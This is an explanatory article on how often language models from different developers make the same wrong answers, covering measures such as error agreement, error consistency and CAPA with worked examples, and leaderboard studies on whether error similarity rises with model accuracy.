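# Shared mistakes across different language models, and whether they grow with capability

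## What it means for different models to make the same mistake

Language models from competing developers often give the same wrong answer to the same question. In one example that spread across social media in February 2026, a user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The user should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. Models from July 2026 still got many questions of this type wrong.

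Shared mistakes matter to anyone who relies on more than one model, for instance by asking a second model to check the first or by taking a vote among five. Both practices assume the models will make different mistakes.

### Joint failure, shared mistakes and repetition

The car-wash question allows only two answers, so any two models that get it wrong give the same wrong answer. Most questions have several possible wrong answers. If one model names Sydney as the capital of Australia and another names Melbourne, they have a joint failure, which means both are wrong on the same question. If both name Sydney, they have also made a shared mistake, which means they gave the same wrong answer.

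Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, both get the same 20 wrong, and give matching wrong answers on 12 of those 20. The joint failure rate is 20%. Error agreement, the share of joint failures on which the answers match, is 60%. Shared mistakes then make up 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% of the test. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the same product for groups of models. Separating the two factors is useful because they can have different causes. Models may fail together because a question is hard, whereas matching wrong answers suggest something more specific, such as a common misconception or misleading wording.

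*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different developers all gave the same answer and were marked wrong on 6 of 198 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On one of the six, they gave an energy of 1900 kilojoules per mole where the expected answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in different units. Arithmetic slips would have produced different answers, but these matched because all four models followed the convention of stating such energies per mole.

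One model repeating its own error is different from several models sharing an error. Jo, in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times with no further instructions, and it never gave the right answer. Those failures show that this model's error is stable, but not whether other models make it too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) makes the same distinction for open-ended writing, between "intra-model repetition" and "inter-model homogeneity". Sampling one model many times and keeping its most common answer protects against random slips, but not against an error the model makes every time.

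### What two models can have in common

A language model is a neural network that developers first pretrain to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. They then turn it into a usable assistant through post-training, which combines several methods. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or an automatic grader score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, and can pass on that model's errors, even between companies.

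A model's architecture is the design of its network, including the kinds of layers it has and how they connect. A model family is a group of models from one developer, or a group that various people have built from the same base model. A base model is a pretrained network that its developer has released for others to adapt.

Most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. The answer key lists the answers that count as correct. In a multiple-choice benchmark, the wrong options are called distractors, and a good distractor is plausible.

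Answer keys contain errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a GPQA question whose listed answer is B and to which all four tested models answered D. The models might share a misconception, or the question could equally be flawed, in which case four correct answers have been recorded as a shared mistake.

### Why independence matters

Two models err independently when one model's failure on a question doesn't change the probability that the other fails on it. The probability that both fail is then the product of their error rates. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to calculate how many tests two model-written programs should both fail if their failures are independent. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, the expected number is F₁F₂/T.

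Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, an error rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, they both fail on 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10 questions on average, or 1%. The second model is then right on about 90 of the first model's 100 errors, and a user who compares the answers has a chance of catching all of those. Joint failure can be even lower, reaching zero if the models fail on entirely different questions. If the errors are fully dependent, both models fail on the same 100 questions, joint failure is 10%, and comparing the answers exposes none of the errors.

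How much to trust an answer that two models agree on also depends on how dependent their errors are. The table below uses the same two models with 10% error rates and gives each question four options. If both models are wrong and choose among the three wrong options at random, they will match a third of the time. The last column divides the rate of shared mistakes by the rate of all agreement, which gives the share of agreed answers that are wrong.

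| Relation between the errors | Both wrong | Both right | Same wrong answer | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, distractors chosen at random | 1% | 81% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Partly dependent, 60% of joint failures match | 5% | 85% | 3% | 3.4% |
| Fully dependent, all joint failures match | 10% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

Agreement cuts the risk of error from 10% to 0.4% if the models are independent, but leaves it at 10% if they are fully dependent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* cautions that agreement across model families is not itself evidence of correctness, which is strictly true only in the bottom row. In the middle row, agreement still removes about two thirds of the risk, but the remaining risk is about eight times what a user who assumed independence would expect.

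Two models can fall in the middle row even if they share no training. Suppose a fifth of the questions are hard, each model misses half of the hard ones, and neither ever misses an easy one. Each model's overall error rate is 10%. Even if their failures on the hard questions are independent, they fail together on 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of the test, five times the 1% that their overall error rates predict. Anyone claiming that models err alike for some deeper reason has to account for this effect of question difficulty.

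### From redundant programs to shared components

Engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before language models. In N-version programming, a technique from the late 1970s, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each worked from the same specification to write a program that decides whether radar echoes call for launching an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all of the programs on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

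Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures were independent, the individual failure rates would predict about 127 such tests, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Knight and Leveson counted joint failures whether or not the wrong outputs matched.

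Some of the faults were recognisable misconceptions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles where the specification called for comparing the angles, a shortcut that fails when numerical precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

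Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of any problem are harder for everyone. They also suggested that compilers and testing may catch the one-off faults and leave the shared ones. Similarly, if progress in language models removes each model's idiosyncratic errors first, the errors left in better models will look more alike, even if nothing has made the models themselves more similar.

The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may deliver less than the theory predicted, not that it is useless. Proponents of the technique still criticised them, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately.

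Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents, language models equipped to write and run software, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Forty-eight of their 69 programs passed the entry test, and two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If three programs each failed 387 times in a million but did so independently, their majority vote would fail less than once in a million, so dependence removed much of the benefit but not all of it. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification, which Knight and Leveson had ruled out as a cause.

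Kleinberg and Raghavan studied the loss of independence in decisions about people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a uniform crop. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second. Its own evaluator would have given it an independent opinion of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how rankings err, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet at that level the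 two would hire better people on average if both used their own evaluators, so sharing an algorithm can do harm even without an unexpected shock.

Competing companies seldom run the same system, but their systems may share parts. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues therefore widened the term monoculture to include systems built in similar ways. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with shared components, such as training data or an underlying model, will more often all fail the same person. Their measure is the observed rate at which all the systems fail the same person, divided by the product of their individual failure rates. For the two 10% models above, that ratio is 1 under independence and 10 under full dependence. Their tests supported the hypothesis for shared training data and gave mixed results for shared underlying models.

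Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), applied the hypothesis to more than 350 language models and asked how often models give the same wrong answer and which features of the models predict it. Researchers since then have mainly asked how much language models share mistakes beyond what their error rates and the difficulty of the questions would produce, and whether this sharing grows with capability. In these studies, capability usually means accuracy on the benchmark in question.

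As models improve, their error agreement can rise while their shared mistakes become rarer, because better models make fewer errors. For example, two weak models might both fail on 30% of a test and give the same wrong answer on 40% of those questions, while two strong models both fail on 5% and give the same wrong answer on 80% of those. Error agreement is twice as high for the strong pair, but shared mistakes fall from 12% of the test to 4%. The strong pair is better for someone counting the errors that get past both models, but gives more reason to worry to someone who already has a wrong answer from one model and hopes the other will contradict it.

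## How shared mistakes are measured

The simplest way to compare two models is to count how often they agree, but accurate models agree on most questions however different they are. Two models with 90% accuracy that err independently are both right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so their right-or-wrong results match on 82%. Two independent models with 50% accuracy match on only 50%, with both right on 25% and both wrong on 25%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to similarity scores that don't adjust for accuracy in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. A rise in raw agreement from one generation of models to the next may therefore be due entirely to higher accuracy.

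Several measures avoid this problem. They differ in what counts as agreement and in how much agreement they attribute to chance. All of them need only the models' outputs, so they work even for models whose developers keep the networks private. But they cannot show whether two models reach an answer in the same way. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) describes similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies.

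### A worked example

Suppose two models take a test of 200 questions with four options each, and each model gets 160 right. Their results combine as follows.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | R = 140 | X = 20 |
| First model wrong | Y = 20 | W = 20 |

On M = 12 of the 20 questions that both models miss, they choose the same distractor.

If the models erred independently, they would both fail on about 40 × 40 / 200 = 8 questions. If they also chose distractors at random, their answers would match on two or three of those. In fact, the models fail together two and a half times as often as expected, and when they do, their wrong answers match nearly twice as often as expected. Raw agreement doesn't reveal either effect, because the right-or-wrong results match on 160 of the 200 questions, or 80%, which is less than the 82% for the two independent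 models with 90% accuracy.

### Error agreement

Error agreement comes straight from these counts:

error agreement = M / W = 12 / 20 = 60%

Models that picked wrong answers at random would agree 33% of the time here, and 1/(k − 1) of the time on questions with k options, so the chance level varies a lot between tests. Kim and colleagues took their multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by the company Hugging Face. The HELM questions have four options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, more than 80% of the questions have ten, and the average chance level is 12.7%. Average error agreement between pairs of models was 60% on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. Relative to chance, agreement was higher on Hugging Face, at more than three times the chance level, compared with less than twice on HELM.

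This baseline assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the distractors. In practice, some distractors attract far more wrong answers than others, which raises error agreement above 1/(k − 1) even for models with nothing in common. Researchers dispute how much of the observed excess this explains.

Error agreement also uses only a small part of the test, the questions that both models get wrong. If two models give the same wrong answer on 12 of 20 such questions, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so a test of 200 questions barely distinguishes this pair from chance. The estimate becomes less precise as models improve, because there are fewer questions that both get wrong. Kim and colleagues could use the measure with some confidence because each leaderboard had more than 12,000 questions.

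### Error consistency and error correlation

Geirhos and colleagues devised error consistency to compare image-recognition networks with people. It depends only on whether each answer was right, not on what the answer was. The formula is that of Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Observed agreement is (R + W) / 200, the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), the share that independent models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would reach. In the example, observed agreement is 0.80 and expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they are right and wrong on the same questions.

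The name "error consistency" is a little misleading because the formula also counts questions that both models get right. Geirhos and colleagues concede this but argue that when two systems are nearly always right, their few errors provide most of the information.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret error consistency in terms of copying. If two models are equally accurate, it equals the probability that the second copies the first's result, in an imagined process where it otherwise performs independently. The example pair behaves as if the second model copied the first's result on 37.5% of the questions, though neither model need actually copy the other.

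The same four counts give the error correlation. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) lists it among the commonly used measures of how far the members of a group of classifiers differ:

error correlation = (RW − XY) / √((R + X)(Y + W)(R + Y)(X + W))

For the example this is (2,800 − 400) / 6,400, which is again 0.375. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, shows that error consistency is a rescaled covariance (covariance measures how two quantities vary together). Error correlation is the same covariance on a different scale. The two measures are equal when the models are equally accurate, as in this example. Otherwise, error consistency is closer to zero.

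Error consistency and error correlation cannot reach 1 when two models differ in accuracy. Suppose one model has 95% accuracy, the other has 70%, and the weaker one fails on every question that the stronger one misses. Their errors overlap as much as these accuracies allow, yet error consistency is only 0.22 and error correlation only 0.35. Klein and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting error consistency without considering both models' accuracies. They also point out that error consistency is zero whenever exactly one model is perfect, and undefined when both are.

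Geirhos and colleagues rejected correlation, citing earlier work that found it unsuitable as a measure of agreement. This objection is strongest for numerical scores, where one rater can always score higher than another and still correlate perfectly with them. With right-or-wrong results, a correlation of 1 means that two models got exactly the same questions right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, prefers correlation, arguing that kappa mixes up dependence with how common the errors are. The choice between kappa and correlation makes little difference when the models have similar accuracy.

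Kohli had nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Across the 36 pairs of models, the error correlation averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the pair in the worked example is typical.

"Error correlation" can refer to two different statistics, so comparisons between papers need care. The formula above is the ordinary, or Pearson, correlation. The tetrachoric correlation assumes that each result depends on a continuous hidden score, that a model fails whenever its score falls below a threshold, and that the hidden scores follow bell curves. It estimates the correlation between those scores, which is higher, at about 0.61 for the example pair. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calculated both statistics from the same answers by 67 models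 to a set of mathematics problems. The average was 0.53 by the ordinary formula and 0.78 by the tetrachoric one. Chen had first used the ordinary figure in a calculation that required the tetrachoric one, and so overstated more than tenfold how far the models' simultaneous failures exceeded the prediction. Chen also proves that for three or more models, no set of pairwise correlations determines the all-wrong rate.

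Neither error consistency nor error correlation adjusts for question difficulty. If two models are each wrong on 10% of a test and both wrong on 5%, purely because the same questions are hard for both, their error consistency is 0.44, higher than in the worked example. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the human answer on 38 items of one dataset. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be far below one, but the paper warns that uneven difficulty can also make errors cluster.

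Small tests also make these numbers noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for error consistency was about 0.2 wide even with 400 questions. When they reanalyzed well-known comparisons of vision models with people, many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

### CAPA

Error consistency depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so two models that choose different wrong answers count as agreeing. Goel and colleagues designed CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct this. It keeps the formula (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) but redefines observed and expected agreement.

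In the simpler version, which uses hard answers, each model contributes the one option it chose. Observed agreement is then the share of questions on which the two answers are the same, right or wrong. In the example this is (R + M) / 200 = 152 / 200 = 0.76. Expected agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

The second term divides the chance that both models are wrong by the number of distractors, because independent models would not always choose the same one. In the example, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 / 3 = 0.653, and CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. If the number of options, k, varies between questions, Goel and colleagues average 1/(k − 1) over the test. With two options there is only one wrong answer, so CAPA equals error consistency.

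The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The average of these sums over all questions is the observed agreement, which is how often the two models would agree if each sampled its answers from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is calculated as before, but with the average probability that each model assigns to the correct option in place of its accuracy.

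Goel and colleagues argue that comparing only hard answers loses information. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Their hard answers differ, although the models are almost identical. If one model instead gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives 0.51 and 0.49, their hard answers match, although the first is nearly certain and the second is almost evenly split. In the full version, which uses the probabilities, observed agreement is about 0.5 in both cases.

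Because CAPA uses probabilities, it also depends on confidence. If two identical models are right on 80% of a set of two-option questions and always assign a probability of 0.8 to the option they prefer, their CAPA is about 0.26. If both became fully certain of the same choices, it would rise to 1. Goel and colleagues intend agreement to count for more when models are confident. But they also report that instruction-tuned models tend to be overconfident on these tests and base models do not, so a difference in CAPA between the two kinds may partly reflect confidence rather than shared mistakes.

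For free-text answers, Goel and colleagues recommend using hard answers and an expected agreement of just p₁p₂, since two independent models would hardly ever produce the same wrong text. If the 200 questions had been open-ended with the same counts, CAPA would be (0.76 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.33. Klein and colleagues note that their cautions about error consistency also apply to CAPA.

### Shared wrong answers among missed questions

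Ross Tieman and Evan Markou, in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a measure that leaves out the questions both models get right. It asks, of the questions that at least one model misses, on what share the two give the same wrong answer:

M / (X + Y + W) = 12 / 60 = 20%

They condition on at least one error because the practical question about a pair is whether the second model exposes the errors of the first. The rate splits exactly into two factors:

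M / (X + Y + W) = [W / (X + Y + W)] × [M / W]

The first factor is the share of missed questions that both models miss, which here is 20 / 60 = 33%. The second is error agreement, which is 60%.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so Tieman and Markou ask each model each question five times and compare all 25 pairings of two models' answers. Suppose that on one question the first model gives the right answer twice and the wrong answer B three times, while the second gives B twice and another wrong answer, C, three times. The second model is always wrong, so all 25 pairings include at least one wrong answer. Both answers are B in 3 × 2 = 6 of them, so the rate for this question is 6 / 25 = 24%. If Tieman and Markou had kept only each model's most common answer, they would have compared B with C and found no match.

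The larger departure from earlier measures is the baseline. Instead of assuming that wrong answers spread evenly over the distractors, Tieman and Markou estimate how they spread from the other 36 models in their study. For each question, they calculate the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from those models match. They average this probability over the questions and multiply it by the share of missed questions that both models would miss if they failed independently, p₁ and p₂ still being the accuracies:

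(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (1 − p₁p₂)

In the example this share is 0.04 / 0.36 = 11%. If the other models spread their wrong answers evenly, two wrong answers match a third of the time, and the baseline is 0.11 × 0.33 = 3.7%. If 75% of their wrong answers instead fall on one distractor, 15% on another and 10% on the third, two wrong answers match about 60% of the time, the same as the example pair's error agreement, and the baseline rises to 6.7%. The pair's rate of 20% is still well above this baseline, but the excess now comes entirely from failing on the same questions, not from choosing the same distractor.

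The choice of baseline matters because, as Tieman and Markou found, wrong answers from different models match up to 3.2 times as often as they would if spread evenly across the wrong options. Their measure ranks pairs of models in nearly the same order as CAPA once both are corrected for chance, but CAPA gives higher values. A baseline taken from other models counts a misconception common to all models as chance. It also corrects only for some distractors being more attractive than others. The 11% is calculated as if each model were equally likely to fail on every question, so question difficulty still inflates the first factor.

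### What each measure leaves out

Two variations of the example show what each measure does not capture. In the first, the models fail on the same 20 questions but never choose the same wrong answer. In the second, only 10 of the questions they fail are the same, and they choose the same wrong answer on 6 of those. Each model's accuracy remains 80% in both variations.

| Measure | Original pair | No matching wrong answers | Half as many joint failures |
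|---|---|---|---|
| Error agreement | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Error consistency and error correlation | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.06 |
| CAPA, hard answers | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Same wrong answer, as a share of questions at least one model misses | 20% | 0% | 9% |
| Shared mistakes per 100 questions | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Error agreement does not depend on how often the models fail together, and error consistency and error correlation do not depend on whether their wrong answers match. CAPA depends on both, but it is above zero even for a pair that shares no mistakes, because it also counts right answers. These two models are both right on 140 questions, while independent models would both be right on 128. A high CAPA therefore shows that two models behave alike, but not necessarily that they share mistakes. The rate that Tieman and Markou use comes closest to tracking shared mistakes in this comparison, but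 a single percentage cannot show which of its two factors changed.

### Shared mistakes per error and per question

The 12 shared mistakes in the example are 60% of the joint failures, 30% of the first model's 40 errors, 20% of the questions that at least one model misses, and 6% of the whole test. These percentages can move in opposite directions as models improve. In a stronger pair tested on the same 200 questions, each model gets 180 right. The two models fail together on 10 questions and give the same wrong answer on 8 of them.

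| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 80% | 90% |
| Joint failures | 20 | 10 |
| Shared mistakes | 12 | 8 |
| Error agreement | 60% | 80% |
| Error consistency and error correlation | 0.375 | 0.444 |
| CAPA, hard answers | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Same wrong answer, as a share of questions at least one model misses | 20% | 27% |
| Shared mistakes per 100 questions | 6 | 4 |

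The stronger models are more alike by every measure of similarity, but they share a third fewer mistakes. Studies that report more similar errors among more capable models measure similarity, not the number of shared mistakes, which often has to fall as accuracy rises. Two models cannot share more mistakes than the better one makes, so a pair of models that are each 95% accurate can share at most 5 mistakes per 100 questions, even if their error agreement is 100%.

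Many practical risks depend on the rate per question. If a company runs 10,000 documents that resemble the test through two models and reviews only the disagreements, it will miss about 600 errors with the weaker pair and 400 with the stronger. But when the first model is wrong, the second gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time in the weaker pair and 40% in the stronger, so comparing the two models' answers catches a smaller share of the first model's errors in the stronger pair.

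The stronger pair's per-question advantage also depends on the questions staying the same. People tend to give better models harder work. If the stronger models are given tasks they get right only 80% of the time, and their errors overlap as much as on the test, they will make more shared mistakes than the weaker pair made on the original questions.

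## Leaderboard studies that found the trend with capability

A leaderboard ranks language models by their scores on a fixed set of benchmarks. Some leaderboards also publish every model's answer to every question, so researchers can compare the mistakes of hundreds of models without running any of them. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 used these published answers. The earliest found that nearly every pair of models shared more mistakes than chance would produce. The other two found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

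All three studies relied heavily on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU test. It has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including business, history and computer science. According to Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation*, MMLU-Pro questions have ten options instead of MMLU's four and require reasoning more often, and experts reviewed the test to remove faulty questions.

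### Shared wrong answers across a whole leaderboard

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, first tested a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Bradley picked nine questions at random from a reading test with three options per question, removed the passages they referred to, and put each question to GPT-4o 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. It still strongly favoured certain options when Bradley removed the question too, leaving only the options. Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation, since a model that had memorised the test would favour the right answers. When Bradley tried one of the questions on seven models, the results suggested that different models might favour the same answers.

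To test this at scale, Bradley used MMLU-Pro answers that a University of Waterloo laboratory had published for 37 models. For each of the 666 pairs of models, Bradley counted how often their answers matched on the questions both had missed, and compared that count with the number expected if the models had chosen at random among the wrong options. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the expected number. A z-score above 3 would occur by chance about once in 700 tries. The lowest z-score was 2.97, and the median was 13.15.

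A z-score measures the strength of the evidence against chance, which depends on the number of joint failures as well as how often the wrong answers match. The median pair had about 4,600 joint failures. For that pair, with ten options per question, a z-score of 13 means that wrong answers match about 17% of the time instead of the 11% expected by chance. At the same match rate, a pair with 994 joint failures, the fewest in the data, would score about 6. Accurate models have fewer joint failures, so their z-scores tend to be lower even if their errors are just as similar. Bradley did not examine whether similarity changes with accuracy, and z-scores are poorly suited to testing this.

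Bradley grouped the models by their wrong answers, using a method that repeatedly joins the most similar models or groups until they form a tree. The main split was between proprietary models and open ones, whose developers release the trained networks. Anthropic's models formed one cluster, and Meta's Llama models formed another that divided into larger and smaller versions. The method recovered much of the family structure from the wrong answers alone, without information about who made each model. Bradley treats the tree as a rough guide because a different grouping method gave less distinct clusters.

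Llama 3 70B Instruct differed sharply from all the other models, although neither its base model nor its successor did. Bradley suggests using it as a relatively independent second opinion. But a fault in how the laboratory collected the model's answers could produce the same pattern, and the model would then be useless for that purpose.

On 160 of the questions, all 37 models chose a wrong answer. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most common one. The actual share varied almost evenly between 23% and 100%. In most of the extreme cases, where nearly all the models chose the same wrong answer, they did so because the question itself was flawed.

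Kim and colleagues also found above-chance error agreement in much larger collections, for every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM. The Hugging Face average of 42% is far higher than the 17% that corresponds to Bradley's median z-score, even though both come from MMLU-Pro. The two figures come from leaderboards that tested different models with different procedures, and many of the Hugging Face models are close relatives. Comparisons within a collection are therefore more informative than its overall level of agreement.

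### Similarity across accuracy bands

Goel and colleagues asked whether similarity rises with capability. They took 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, all official releases by developers such as Meta, Google, Mistral and Qwen. They used two of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. Both are broad multiple-choice tests on which the best models in the sample did reasonably well but still made many mistakes. Big Bench Hard has 23 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of objects as people swap them, and its questions have 2 to 19 options. Some MMLU-Pro questions appear more than once with their options shuffled, so Goel and colleagues kept only the 11,828 whose wording and correct option were the same in every model's file.

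They ranked the models by accuracy and split them into five bands of about 26. For each model, they then averaged CAPA, their accuracy-corrected similarity score, over the models from other developers in the same band.

The bands ensure that both models in a pair have similar accuracy. If a strong model were paired with a weak one, their average accuracy would describe neither of them. A large gap in accuracy also limits how similar two models' errors can be, as the previous section showed for error consistency. Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer because one model may have been built from the other or trained on its outputs. If the upper bands contained more of these pairs, similarity due to shared origin could look like an effect of capability. Leaving them out doesn't address distillation from one company's model into another's.

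Average similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, though the values were modest. In a side comparison of models with seven to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had a CAPA of 0.04 as base models and 0.17 after instruction tuning. Similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models.

The rise appeared in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, so no single subject produced it. It also appeared in most Big Bench Hard tasks, though less clearly in some. Each of those tasks has at most 250 questions, too few for a precise estimate.

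Goel and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other measures. The full version of CAPA depends partly on the models' confidence, but similarity also rose when they used only the models' chosen answers instead of their probabilities. Error consistency rose too, as did a version of CAPA that compares all the models in a band at once, including those from the same family.

The exception was a measure based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which gave a flat, noisy line. It compares the probabilities that two models assign to the options and does not adjust for accuracy. The line is probably flat because the measure counts shared uncertainty as similarity. Two models that give each of ten options a probability of 10% are identical by this measure, but their CAPA is zero. If the weakest models spread probability across the options on most questions, they already score as similar, which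 leaves little room for similarity to rise with capability.

That example also suggests a simpler explanation for part of the trend. The 130 models include some very small ones, such as Pythia with 160 million parameters, which were probably close to guessing on ten-option questions. Models that guess make the same errors only by chance. As they improve, models start to prefer particular answers, right or wrong, and their errors can begin to match. A rise from the bottom of the ranking is therefore not surprising. For anyone relying on the best models, it matters more whether similarity keeps rising among models that are already competent.

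### How much agreement rises with accuracy

Kim and colleagues studied more capable models. Their largest dataset contains answers from 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard to 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions. They started with the 500 most accurate of the leaderboard's 2,041 models and found usable answers for 451. Of these, they kept every model from a major developer and up to five from each individual who had adapted other people's models.

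Their second collection comes from HELM and contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 MMLU questions. The models come from 15 companies. The Hugging Face leaderboard had only open models, but this collection includes leading proprietary models of the time, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Kim and colleagues ran regressions on pairs of models from both collections to estimate how a pair's error agreement varies with several features at once. The features include whether the two models come from the same company and how accurate each one is. For Hugging Face, they also include architecture and size. Each feature's coefficient estimates how error agreement varies with that feature when the others stay the same.

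Accuracy enters the regression in standard deviations from the average model. A value of 1 means a model is better than average by roughly the typical spread between models, and −1 means it is worse by the same amount. If a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of two HELM models from different companies, the result is

error agreement = 0.602 + 0.055a₁ + 0.054a₂ + 0.026a₁a₂

For two average models, a₁ and a₂ are zero and predicted error agreement is 60%. The next two terms raise it by about 5.5 percentage points if either model is one standard deviation better and the other stays average. The last term, an interaction, makes the effect of one model's accuracy depend on the other's. Improving the first model by one standard deviation adds about 8 points if the second is one standard deviation above average, but only about 3 if it is one below. Predicted agreement is therefore highest when both models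 are accurate.

For Hugging Face models that differ in both company and architecture and are otherwise average, the equation is

error agreement = 0.398 + 0.014a₁ + 0.013a₂ + 0.023a₁a₂

Here the interaction is larger than the separate effects. Improving one model adds nearly 4 points if the other model is one standard deviation above average, but subtracts about 1 point if the other is one standard deviation below.

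Kim and colleagues also ran the regressions for how often two models agree across all questions, and for how often they agree on the questions that at least one of them misses. Agreement on a question that either model misses is always a shared mistake, and Tieman and Markou later used this second rate. The two rates together can be used to calculate how many mistakes a pair shares. If two models agree on a share A of all questions and a share E of those that at least one misses, both are right on (A − E) / (1 − E) of the test, and the rest of their agreement consists of shared mistakes. For two average HELM models, A is 0.69 and E is 0.24, so both are right on 59% of the questions and share a mistake on about 10%.

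The table applies these regressions to pairs of equally accurate models from different companies. "Below" and "above" mean one standard deviation from the average.

| | Both below average | Both average | Both above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM: error agreement | 52% | 60% | 74% |
| HELM: same wrong answer, as a share of questions at least one model misses | 23% | 24% | 32% |
| HELM: shared mistakes per 100 questions | 13 | 10 | 7 |
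| Hugging Face: error agreement | 39% | 40% | 45% |
| Hugging Face: same wrong answer, as a share of questions at least one model misses | 26% | 24% | 26% |
| Hugging Face: shared mistakes per 100 questions | 19 | 16 | 16 |

As accuracy rises on HELM, both measures of similarity rise and the number of shared mistakes falls by about half. The same pattern appeared in the previous section's comparison of a weaker and a stronger pair of models.

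The trend is weaker on Hugging Face, where error agreement hardly differs between the below-average and average pairs and rises only above the average. One reason is that Kim and colleagues selected the most accurate models on the leaderboard, so the models differ less in accuracy. Based on the regressions, the three columns correspond to accuracies of about 39%, 46% and 52% on Hugging Face, compared with 60%, 71% and 85% on HELM. But even per point of accuracy, error agreement rises only about half as fast on Hugging Face.

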